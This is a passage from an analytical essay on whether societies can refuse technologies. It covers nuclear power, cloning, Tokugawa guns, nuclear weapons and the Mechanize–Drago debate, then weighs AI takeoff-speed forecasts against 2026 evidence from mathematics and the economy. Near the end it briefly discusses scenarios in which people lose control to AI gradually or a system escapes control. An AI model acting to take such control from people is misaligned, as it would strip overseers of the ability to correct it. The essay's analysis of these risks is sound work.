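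It is also uncertain how far Americans refused nuclear power. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and Heninger blames regulators who kept tightening the rules, sometimes during construction. But growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after 1973, so power companies had less reason to build new plants of any kind. Whatever the cause, a country that builds few reactors does not learn to build them cheaply, so a refusal can sustain itself, much as an early lead does in Arthur's model.

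Societies can also reverse their refusals. In 2025, Belgium repealed its law phasing out nuclear power. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton (2025) describe technology companies turning to reactors to power AI, and point out that the industry has had similar bursts of optimism since the 1950s.

Heninger's weakest case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of volunteers a vaccine or a dummy injection and wait to see who catches the disease. A challenge trial needs fewer people and takes about two months. More than 38,000 people offered to take part in one for COVID-19. Heninger calculated that a vaccine two months sooner would have saved the United States $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion.

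His timetable does not seem to work, though. AI Impacts also says that researchers need at least eight months before such a trial to grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Eight months of preparation and two months of testing would have ended in about November, when Pfizer announced its results anyway. Heninger's more aggressive plan, to skip the preparation and expose volunteers to sick people, would have been faster and much more dangerous.

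Ethics boards slow medical research, and they have reason to. The United States has required boards to approve research on people since 1974, after scandals such as the one at the Willowbrook school, where doctors infected disabled children with hepatitis. People blame a board for approving a harmful study but rarely notice when it rejects a useful one. Even so, the boards have delayed research rather than banned it. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, between 1970 and 2018. They have since begun a series for COVID-19, and *Assessing the risks of current COVID-19 challenge trials systematically* judged the risks clearly acceptable for eligible participants.

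The main doubt raised in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue the technologies it studies. Their benefits to the public ran to trillions of dollars, but any one company or government might have kept only about $10 billion. The doubt is justified, because the cases show that public disapproval and regulation can hold back a technology that is very useful to the world, but they don't show this for one that would make its owner rich or powerful at others' expense.

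### Clones and muskets

Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries soon banned human cloning. The United States never passed a federal ban, but there is no good evidence that anyone has cloned a person there or anywhere else. The incentive was small. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and couples who could not have children already had fertility treatment and donors. Cloning also offered governments no quick way to raise an army, because clones would take about twenty years to grow up.

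People did not refuse cloning where they found it worthwhile. Breeders clone cattle, dogs and polo ponies, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. The same year He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A single researcher was able to break the rule, though few others seem to have wanted to follow him.

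The most famous story of a society refusing a weapon comes from Japan. Portuguese traders brought muskets to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and its lord bought two and had a swordsmith copy them. Within a generation, Japanese armies were using guns in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, wrote that the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than two centuries. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

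Japanese historians reject Perrin's story. Tamara Enomoto, who studies the arms trade at Meiji University, reports that they found both warriors and villagers had guns throughout the period, and that gun control campaigners still repeat his version. Farmers used guns to kill or frighten animals that ate their crops. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT), the Tokugawa shoguns restricted who could make and own weapons, but gunsmiths continued to supply the shogunate.

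Japan did stop competing to improve its guns. The shoguns had won the civil wars, closed most foreign trade and wanted no armed rivals at home, so they had little reason to develop better weapons. When Commodore Perry's ships arrived in 1853, many Japanese soldiers still carried matchlocks of a kind Europeans had stopped using by the early eighteenth century. This fits Dafoe's theory well, since guns stopped improving when competition ended, and the Japanese rearmed within a few years of its return.

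### Who has the bomb, and who could forget it

Nuclear weapons should be the hardest technology to refuse, since they bring power over others and no other weapon matches them. Nine states have them, though in 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 might during the 1970s. About thirty states have looked into getting them, and most stopped. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon theirs. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it had made itself.

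For most of the states that stopped pursuing nuclear weapons, American protection was a partial substitute. Others signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which offered help with civilian nuclear power in return for a promise not to build bombs. It also provided inspectors to check that neighbours kept the same promise. Factories for enriching uranium are also large, expensive and hard to hide. Treaties are much less effective without inspection. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its programme.

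Most countries have refused nuclear weapons for decades, though the world as a whole has not. Under Dafoe's mechanism, states without the bomb should lose out to states with it. Japan and Germany have done well enough without one, though both are allies of the United States, which has thousands.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked in 1995 whether people could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. They interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories and found that much of what the designers knew was tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain from practice and cannot fully write down. No one can calculate exactly how a bomb will behave, so designers learn over years of tests to judge whether a change is small enough to trust. Soviet scientists took four years to copy the Nagasaki bomb, even though spies had given them detailed descriptions of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi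 concluded that nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented if designers retired without training successors through practice.

A later episode supports them. Around 2000 the United States wanted to refurbish some of its warheads and found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material inside them. It had closed the factory, kept poor records and lost most of the staff. When engineers rebuilt the process, the product did not work properly, because the original process had depended on an impurity that nobody knew was important.

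But they had it working again within several years. The Soviet delay was also due largely to the time it took to produce plutonium. Anyone who starts again knows that a bomb is possible, which the physicists of 1939 did not. Losing the skill would probably add years to a new programme, which might give other countries time to notice.

### The future as a riverbed

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, published a bold statement of determinism, *The future of AI is already written*. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but not keep it from the valley floor. They expect people to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone decides.

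They begin with the tech tree, a term from strategy games for the way each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before people could grind lenses, for example. But this dependence doesn't determine which inventions come next, since lens-grinders could go on to make telescopes, microscopes or neither. Heilbroner's 1967 argument has the same gap.

The essay then cites simultaneous inventions. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in 1937. Barnett and colleagues also quote Merton's claim that single discoveries are the exception. Merton offered this as a hypothesis, and later counts support it only for important inventions, if at all. Their newest example is OpenAI's language model GPT-4. From the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, they infer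 that enough computing power to train it first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But Nvidia's revenue depends on how many chips people decided to buy, so it isn't an outside condition that then led people to build large models.

They cite isolated societies as evidence, noting that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, money, cotton cloth, the number zero and kings. Spain got zero and cotton through the Arab world, so the comparison is between two hemispheres, though it is still striking. They also list the wheel as something that separate civilisations invented, although people in ancient Mexico used it only on clay figurines. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, but a list of resemblances cannot show that, because it leaves out the problems that people solved differently.

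They next argue that rejecting nuclear power doesn't count as refusing a technology, because coal and gas do the same job for nearly the same price. The real test, in their view, is a technology that nothing can replace, and their example is nuclear weapons. They are right about substitutes, as the cases above mostly confirm. Their weapons example is weaker, because they mention the countries that built them but not the much larger number that held back.

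In three of their other examples, governments tried to control who used a technology that was already in use. Catholic rulers censored printers but could not stop Protestantism, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery but smugglers took the designs abroad, and the American government failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. This kind of control is harder than a society declining to use a technology. The Ottoman Empire had no Turkish-language press until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg, although historians disagree about whether sultans had banned printing or there was little demand for it.

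They admit that human cloning looks like a real exception, but answer that cloning would take decades to bring any advantage and that one generation is too short to judge. That is reasonable about cloning, but it weakens their general claim because they do not say how long a refusal would have to last to count.

By this point they claim only that people cannot forgo a technology with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", which is close to Dafoe's position. They think full automation is such a technology. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no people present. So, they argue, AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, and a country that declines it will fall far behind. This is the strongest part of the essay, because if machines can do nearly every job more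 cheaply, the gap in growth between adopters and others could be far larger than the one point a year in the example above. The argument leaves open how soon that might happen.

They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, but that does not follow even so. They accept that people can delay a technology. If people can delay one technology without delaying another, the order in which technologies arrive is not fixed.

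They end by arguing that full automation is desirable because it could bring great wealth and longer lives. This needs a separate argument, since something inevitable can still be bad. Earlier in 2025, Barnett had estimated that the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to live on was about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize expects taxes, investments and charity to support people instead.

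### Drago's reply

Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, answered Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute. He compares Mechanize's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who is saved, and thinks both excuse people from responsibility for what they do.

Drago's first argument is that societies often fail to use or keep what they could have had. Besides the Mexican wheel, he cites a Greek geared device for predicting the positions of the Sun and Moon, which nobody matched until the fourteenth century, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost. Large parts of the world also never developed states. These are good counterexamples to a fixed order of development, but they are poor evidence that people can steer technology. The Romans' successors, for example, did not decide against concrete. Drago partly admits this when he says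 that either civilisations choose, or they sometimes miss the best technology, but only the first possibility would support his case.

Renewable energy is much better evidence. Solar power was far too expensive to compete with coal, but governments paid for it anyway because they were worried about pollution and the climate. Factories made more panels, the price fell, and solar is now among the cheapest sources of electricity. Renewables supplied about a third of the world's electricity in 2025, not close to half, as Drago writes, and much of that came from dams that have nothing to do with climate policy. Wind and solar supplied roughly a sixth, up from almost nothing in 2000.

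Subsidies for solar panels are an example of differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others so that protective ones arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002. It requires that people see the danger early, that the protective technology not depend on the dangerous one, and that someone pay for the protective technology before it makes a profit, but it doesn't require anyone to stop a technology permanently. Solar panels met all three conditions. Barnett and colleagues could reply that panels became cheap only because physics allowed it. That is true, but without the subsidies they would probably have become cheap later.

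Drago's other example, the Moon landings, is more mixed. The American government got people to the Moon decades before any market would have, and its orders helped the young microchip industry. Then the funding stopped, and nobody returned to the surface for more than fifty years after 1972. Political will can bring a technology about sooner, but people may stop using it if they have no continuing reason to.

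Drago also thinks the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable, because if people develop a technology, it must have offered a decisive advantage, and if they don't, it must not have. Used that way, the thesis explains nothing. Measuring the advantage before looking at who adopted the technology could fix this. Dafoe's version is better because it makes a testable prediction, that refusals will be rarer and shorter where rivalry is stronger. Tokugawa Japan and Milner and Solstad's figures fit this prediction, but the many states without nuclear weapons fit it only if one counts their alliances.

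Drago proposes that people build AI tools that make workers more productive. He argues that such tools have more potential customers than systems that replace workers, so their makers would learn faster and cut costs sooner. That may be so for a while, but a few large employers can outspend millions of individuals. Drago says he cannot guarantee his plan will work.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the argument. The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, under the line "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" Workshop Labs is building the product Drago recommends, AI models that each work for one person. Nir Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, advises readers to notice who calls a technology inevitable and what they gain by it. That is good advice, but it applies equally to people who sell the alternative, and it doesn't show which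 argument is sound. Drago, for example, says that people who believed their cause was inevitable would not need to recruit, but they would need to if they wanted to be first.

### Why the idea survives outside universities

In May 2026 the historian G. Pascal Zachary asked in Technology and Society why public talk about technology remains determinist when most scholars of the subject gave up determinism long ago. His main example is the American senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video in October 2025 warning that AI could destroy about 100 million American jobs in ten years. Zachary says that Sanders and the engineers who build AI both treat it as a force that arrives from outside. They talk about putting up guardrails but seldom about building something else.

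Zachary wonders whether this is a kind of false consciousness, Friedrich Engels's term for beliefs whose real causes the believer doesn't see. That seems harsh on Sanders, who also proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the rich. Sanders takes the arrival of the machines as given but thinks their effects on society are not fixed, and these views are consistent.

Misa's point about scale offers a simpler explanation. Most people have no say when a few companies decide what to build, so the results seem outside their control. Langdon Winner, whom Zachary wants scholars to read again, made a similar complaint some 25 years ago. He wrote that ideas such as interpretive flexibility help historians reconstruct old choices but are "distinctly impotent" for problems people face now.

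Scholars also disagreed about determinism. Schroeder's *Rethinking Science, Technology, and Social Change* (2007) defended it using historical comparisons, and Dafoe also defended it in 2015. Some of the public's belief in determinism may persist because it is partly right.

Describing a technological race can also help to cause it. Zachary's example is the letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 and the physicist Leo Szilard mostly wrote. It warned that a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb might be possible and hinted that Germany was working on one. The Manhattan Project grew out of the American response, but Germany never made a serious attempt to build a bomb. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned this at Los Alamos late in 1944, he resigned because the German threat had been his reason for coming, while almost everyone else stayed.

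## 2018 to 2026: what the record implies for forecasts of sudden change from AI

The atomic bomb is also the invention AI forecasters argue about most. Some expect AI to change the world abruptly and cite the bomb as proof that one invention can leap far ahead of everything before it. Others expect very fast change without a sudden break, and answer that almost no other technology advanced as suddenly as the bomb did.

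In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI would bring change with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson thought AI would develop over decades or centuries, as farming and industry had, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Yudkowsky expected it to develop much faster. In 2021 he resumed the argument, this time with Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI. The second debate is more useful because the two men looked for predictions on which they differed.

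### Four years or one

In 2018 Christiano stated the gradual view in a form that could be tested. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. People call this a "slow takeoff", which is misleading because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). World output took about 15 years to double even in the boom after the Second World War. Christiano meant that AI would transform the economy before the most powerful systems arrived.

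He argues that a worse version of something is usually easier to build. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would still be very valuable, so somebody would build and sell it earlier. Investors would expect the profits and spend heavily, which would use up the easy improvements and make progress steadier.

AI Impacts looked for precedents in estimates of past world output, but the estimates for prehistory are too coarse to support many conclusions. In one 15,000-year stretch, output grew by about $0.6 billion, when it would have had to grow by $1.8 billion to double.

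Yudkowsky doubted that there would be any such economic warning. He thought regulators and habits would keep weaker AI out of most industries, so growth would stay ordinary until some system was capable enough to get around them. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the wait for one had little to do with technology.

Yudkowsky denied that steady improvement in a design must produce steady improvement in its effects. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons releases the next. If every 1,000 neutrons release 999 in the next generation, the reaction dies away, and after 10,000 generations fewer than one in 20,000 remains. If they release 1,001, the number grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. He thought AI that improves AI might cross a similar threshold.

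Christiano accepted the feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, but expected people to see it building up. If AI makes research twice as fast, and the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on, the endless series of doublings would fit into a year. The same kind of curve predicted infinitely large ships by 1869, so something would have to interrupt it. The early doublings would still be slow enough to notice.

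A gradual change can be very quick. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. By comparison, American factories took about thirty years to switch from steam engines to electric motors.

### What they took from past inventions

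Christiano thought AI would resemble aeroplanes, computers, solar panels and most other technologies, and accused Yudkowsky of assuming it would resemble nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that the other examples supported him too, since the machines before the Wright brothers' did not fly 80 per cent as well as theirs. Christiano answered that the first aeroplane was nearly useless, which is why so few people had tried to build one, and that aeroplanes mattered only after an industry had spent decades improving them.

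Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether the atomic bomb was a sudden break. Christiano noted that it came from the country that was outspending every other on weapons, and that it took years and tens of billions of dollars in today's money. Yudkowsky thought this reasoning could explain away any break, because someone can always find a measure, such as destruction per dollar, on which the bomb looks ordinary. He has a point, since the bomb was thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per kilogram but hardly ahead in explosive power per dollar. But the choice of measure can just as easily exaggerate a break, as it did with the transatlantic telegraph.

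In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their wins and losses. DeepMind's later program stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate but took roughly five. After some adjustments, he put the program about ten years ahead of trend, which was the threshold AI Impacts used for a discontinuity. He thought the jump happened because hardly anyone had spent money on Go before. If so, it is weaker evidence about fields in which companies already spend billions.

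Yudkowsky considered human evolution the best precedent for sudden change from AI. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet humans build reactors and chimpanzees don't, so a small change in design can greatly increase ability. Christiano replied that natural selection never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas engineers deliberately make AI as useful as they can. This fits the AI Impacts finding that jumps cluster in measures nobody was trying hard to improve. But Christiano's reply is still an argument from one species, and it doesn't show how smoothly usefulness rises when people do try to increase it.

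Rohin Shah proposed starting from the rate at which past technologies had jumped, perhaps 5 per cent, and changing it only for a specific reason. Nuño Sempere objected that 24 per cent of the technologies in his own count had a big jump. Shah answered that the count included jumps anywhere in a technology's history, while the forecast concerns one at the point where AI reaches human ability. If a technology's history has ten stretches equally likely to contain a jump, a 24 per cent chance overall means a chance of under 3 per cent in any one of them.

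Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky, objected that base rates do not limit what physics allows. He was right that someone in 1800 who learned that a new kind of physics would allow bombs able to destroy a city could not have estimated their power from the history of buildings and ships. Shah replied that he saw nothing in AI comparable to a new physics, and they disagree mainly on this point. If general intelligence depends on some missing insight, past inventions are a poor guide to what happens when someone finds it, but they are a better guide if it comes from adding to existing methods.

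### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one bet, about whether an AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) puts the chance at 8 per cent for Christiano and at least 16 per cent for Yudkowsky.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad under the same rules as the students (Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google DeepMind's system did the same, and Christiano conceded his bet with Yudkowsky.

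The result should move an observer only modestly. Both men had thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so it doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Christiano had put the chance of an abrupt takeoff at 30 per cent, or odds of 3 to 7. Doubling gives 6 to 7, or 46 per cent, close to the 50 per cent he had said he would move to. But he had also warned that the bet was a poor test of whether progress is continuous, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was no trend to break.

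### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the history of electricity as a guide to AI. They call AI "normal" because they expect people and institutions to remain in control of it and its large economic effects to take decades. The term does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI will decide its own future.

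Their argument depends on separating several processes that people lump together as AI progress:

- Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, that can do new things.
- Companies turn the methods into products that do a particular job reliably enough to sell.
- People and firms decide to adopt the products.
- Firms, professions and laws then adapt, as factories did when their owners moved the machines and rebuilt around electric motors.

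A method can improve in months, but that does little to speed up the later steps, because a hospital still has to find out whether a product works on its own patients. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

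Adopting a technology is different from using it heavily. Surveys found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. This is the distinction David Edgerton drew between the history of inventions and the history of use.

The essay is strongest on jobs in which mistakes have serious consequences and organisations have to change. It is weaker on software, where a customer can install a new version overnight and mistakes are often easy to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the outcome they think most typical, without putting probabilities on others, so their view is hard to disprove in the short run. Their account of how AI spreads does not rule out a sudden advance in methods.

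### Inventions that speed up invention

The main reply is that AI, unlike the steam engine, might invent better versions of itself. If so, the slow spread of past technologies is a poor guide, because AI would keep improving faster while people were still adapting to it.

The contrast with earlier inventions is slightly overstated, since machinists used lathes to make better lathes and engineers have long used computers to design chips. These tools made inventors more productive, but people still did most of the thinking, which AI may change.

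How much AI's contribution to research would matter depends on how quickly new ideas are getting harder to find. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite an estimate that research productivity, the progress a given research effort produces, halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year to keep progress steady. If AI doubled the total effort once, it would offset only about 13 years of decline. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep multiplying the effort, which is the feedback Christiano and Yudkowsky both had in mind.

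The work that AI cannot do also limits the gain. If AI instantly did 80 per cent of the work in a research project, the project would still take a fifth of its old time, so it would go only five times as fast.

Google DeepMind is well placed to know how much AI speeds up AI research, but its statements conflict. A company report described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up. AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the lab's own index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed one model's above-trend score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a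 major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab might need a lot of help from AI just to stay on its old trend, and that help would not show up in a steady index. But that doesn't fit well with the lab's own explanation of the one model that beat the trend. The October report deserves more weight because it is backed by figures, while the November remark is a judgement made in an interview, though the report describes a period that had already ended.

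### Disagreements about history

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that much of the dispute over AI's future is about history and philosophy. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect general AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who don't. Each side must answer three questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run.

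People have long given bad answers to the question of how long exponential growth can last. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth in coal extraction and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machine and human intelligence to merge in the 2040s, makes a more careful argument. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then levelling off, but argues that a new technology takes over each time, so overall progress stays exponential. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks the whole sequence is one larger S-curve and that we are near its middle.

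Past data alone cannot easily show whether growth will continue or level off. An S-curve starts out almost identical to an exponential and falls below it by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 5 per cent of the ceiling, it is 5 per cent below the exponential, a gap that ordinary noise would hide. At half the ceiling, it is half as high as the exponential. To know which curve a trend is following, one has to know the ceiling already. Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of people, but the share has since passed 90 per cent.

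Fisher and Severini are right that neither side can settle the question with a graph, but they wrote in January 2025, and there is now evidence on some of the questions they treated as philosophical. They report the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI which learns from people will not do better than people when there is little information about what a good outcome would be. That may well be true of management, where good decisions are hard to recognise, but it does not extend to mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and AI has now proved theorems that nobody had managed to prove.

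People who expect gradual change can be determinists too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines recent scenarios in which people lose control to AI little by little, as it takes over jobs, culture and government. He objects that every feedback in these scenarios makes matters worse, and no strike, election or boycott interrupts the process. Jedlička expects resistance, differences between countries, and reversals. He also thinks the largest disruption might come before the technology does, because people act on what they expect, much as customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail. He calls this a "social singularity".

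Italy's votes against nuclear power and Mexico's ban on geoengineering tests support Jedlička's point about resistance. They are weaker evidence that resistance would stop AI, since those countries lost little by refusing, whereas a country that refused a decisive technology might fall behind. Jedlička also gives no sizes or dates for his mechanisms, so they widen the range of possible futures without showing which are likely.

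### Test scores and theorems

In 2026 AI capabilities improved faster than people who forecast slow progress had expected. In March the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles whose rules players must work out for themselves. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

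Nobody can convert the change between the March and November scores into years of progress, because the test has no earlier trend. A percentage score can also make steady improvement look sudden. If a model starts at 1 per cent and its odds of solving a puzzle double every month, it will score 4 per cent after two months, 14 after four, 39 after six and 72 after eight. The March and November scores are equally compatible with such a path and with one big jump in between.

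Mathematics has a much longer record, which allows a discontinuity calculation like those AI Impacts made. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That was more than the total from 1992 to 2025, which was therefore at most 31 in 34 years, or about 0.9 a year.

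| Earlier rate assumed | Years needed for 32 problems | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 1992–2025, at most 0.9 a year | At least 35 | At least 34 years |
| Best single year before 2026, 4 problems | 8 | About 7 years |

Measured against the average earlier rate, this is a substantial discontinuity, though possibly short of the hundred years of progress that AI Impacts called large. Measured against the best earlier year, it would not qualify as a discontinuity. The average is the fairer choice, because no decade came near a steady four a year. But the list may understate the old rate, since a problem solved quickly has little time to become famous. A count also gives the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved in November with the help of internal Claude models, the same weight as a much easier problem. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among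 the top 300 problems, rather than the majority some suspected, compared with a quarter of human results in the past decade.

AI's ability has grown in smaller steps than the jump in solved problems suggests. After the olympiad in July 2025, AI models had a week in February 2026 to answer ten research questions and solved over half (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). In May an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) treats as a historic result. By August another OpenAI model had solved ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each (Willison, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, 2026).

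Then on 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 problems at once. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that it fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 per cent. It therefore fully solved only about 6 per cent of the problems it attempted. Christiano's view would predict roughly this for a system partway through a range of difficulty, although progress through that range took months.

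The closest comparison is the record for crossing the Atlantic, which jumped once steadily improving aeroplanes could fly that far. AI's mathematical ability also improved step by step until it passed the level that famous problems require. Someone who tracked only which famous problems AI had solved would have had almost no warning.

### How far AI has spread

The rest of the economy has changed much less. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who admires the new mathematics, wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects the ideas to lead to some.

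A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60 per cent. That is fast adoption for a technology most people first met when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But these figures include firms that only draft an occasional letter with AI as well as firms that have reorganised around it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms used AI little or not at all. They judged its effects on productivity and jobs to be small so far, and thought a recent pickup in productivity had probably started for other reasons. They finished most of the work in June, before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn.

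AI has raised output mainly because companies are spending so much to build it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, since the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the rise in share prices, which makes people spend more, brought the total to about 0.6 per cent. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" and left them out of the calculation. His estimate comes from one model and measures the extra demand that the building work created, whereas the studies of steam and electricity measured how much more each worker produced. Much of the extra demand would vanish if the building stopped.

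The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest in a year, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). At that pace output doubles in about 21 years. Christiano's test is about the world economy, but US growth would have to rise more than fivefold to reach the rate it requires.

This is a problem for anyone who expects both a slow takeoff and very powerful AI before 2030. A four-year doubling that began in 2027 would end in 2030, and nothing in the output figures suggests that one is about to start. Such a forecaster has to give up either the early date or the expectation that economic growth will give warning. Some forecasters had already stopped using output as a measure, arguing that people could lose control of AI before growth accelerates. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth followed by a break, while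 Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary growth followed by decades of adjustment. Both views fit the figures so far, so the figures give no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Which forecasts the past can narrow

Past technologies are the best guide to effects that require millions of people to change what they do. Steam took about eighty years to have its greatest effect on growth, and electricity about forty. A forecast that AI will raise growth to 19 per cent a year within a few years therefore needs a specific reason to expect a much shorter delay.

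There are reasons to expect a shorter delay for AI than for electricity, perhaps a much shorter one. AI reaches its users over an internet that already exists, whereas electricity companies had to build their own networks. Electricity's delay was long partly because owners kept old factories, so new firms that organise themselves around AI from the start could avoid some of it. The founders of Mechanize think that AI able to replace workers entirely would not have to wait for them to adapt. As of 2026, however, there is little evidence of how short the delay will be.

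The record is a much weaker guide to what AI will be able to do. Big jumps were uncommon among past technologies, but not rare enough to rule one out, and they came most often in measures of performance that people had put little effort into improving. General AI research now receives enormous effort, which favours steady progress. But that effort has been growing very fast, and a steady trend that steep can take a system from useless to superhuman on a particular task within a year or two, as it did in mathematics.

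A capability can also matter before it spreads. Electric motors had to reach thousands of factories to change American productivity, but a single government used the atomic bomb within weeks of its first test. Forecasts that one company or state will gain a dangerous ability, or lose control of a system that has one, do not depend on how many businesses use AI, so the slow spread of steam and electricity is not evidence against them.
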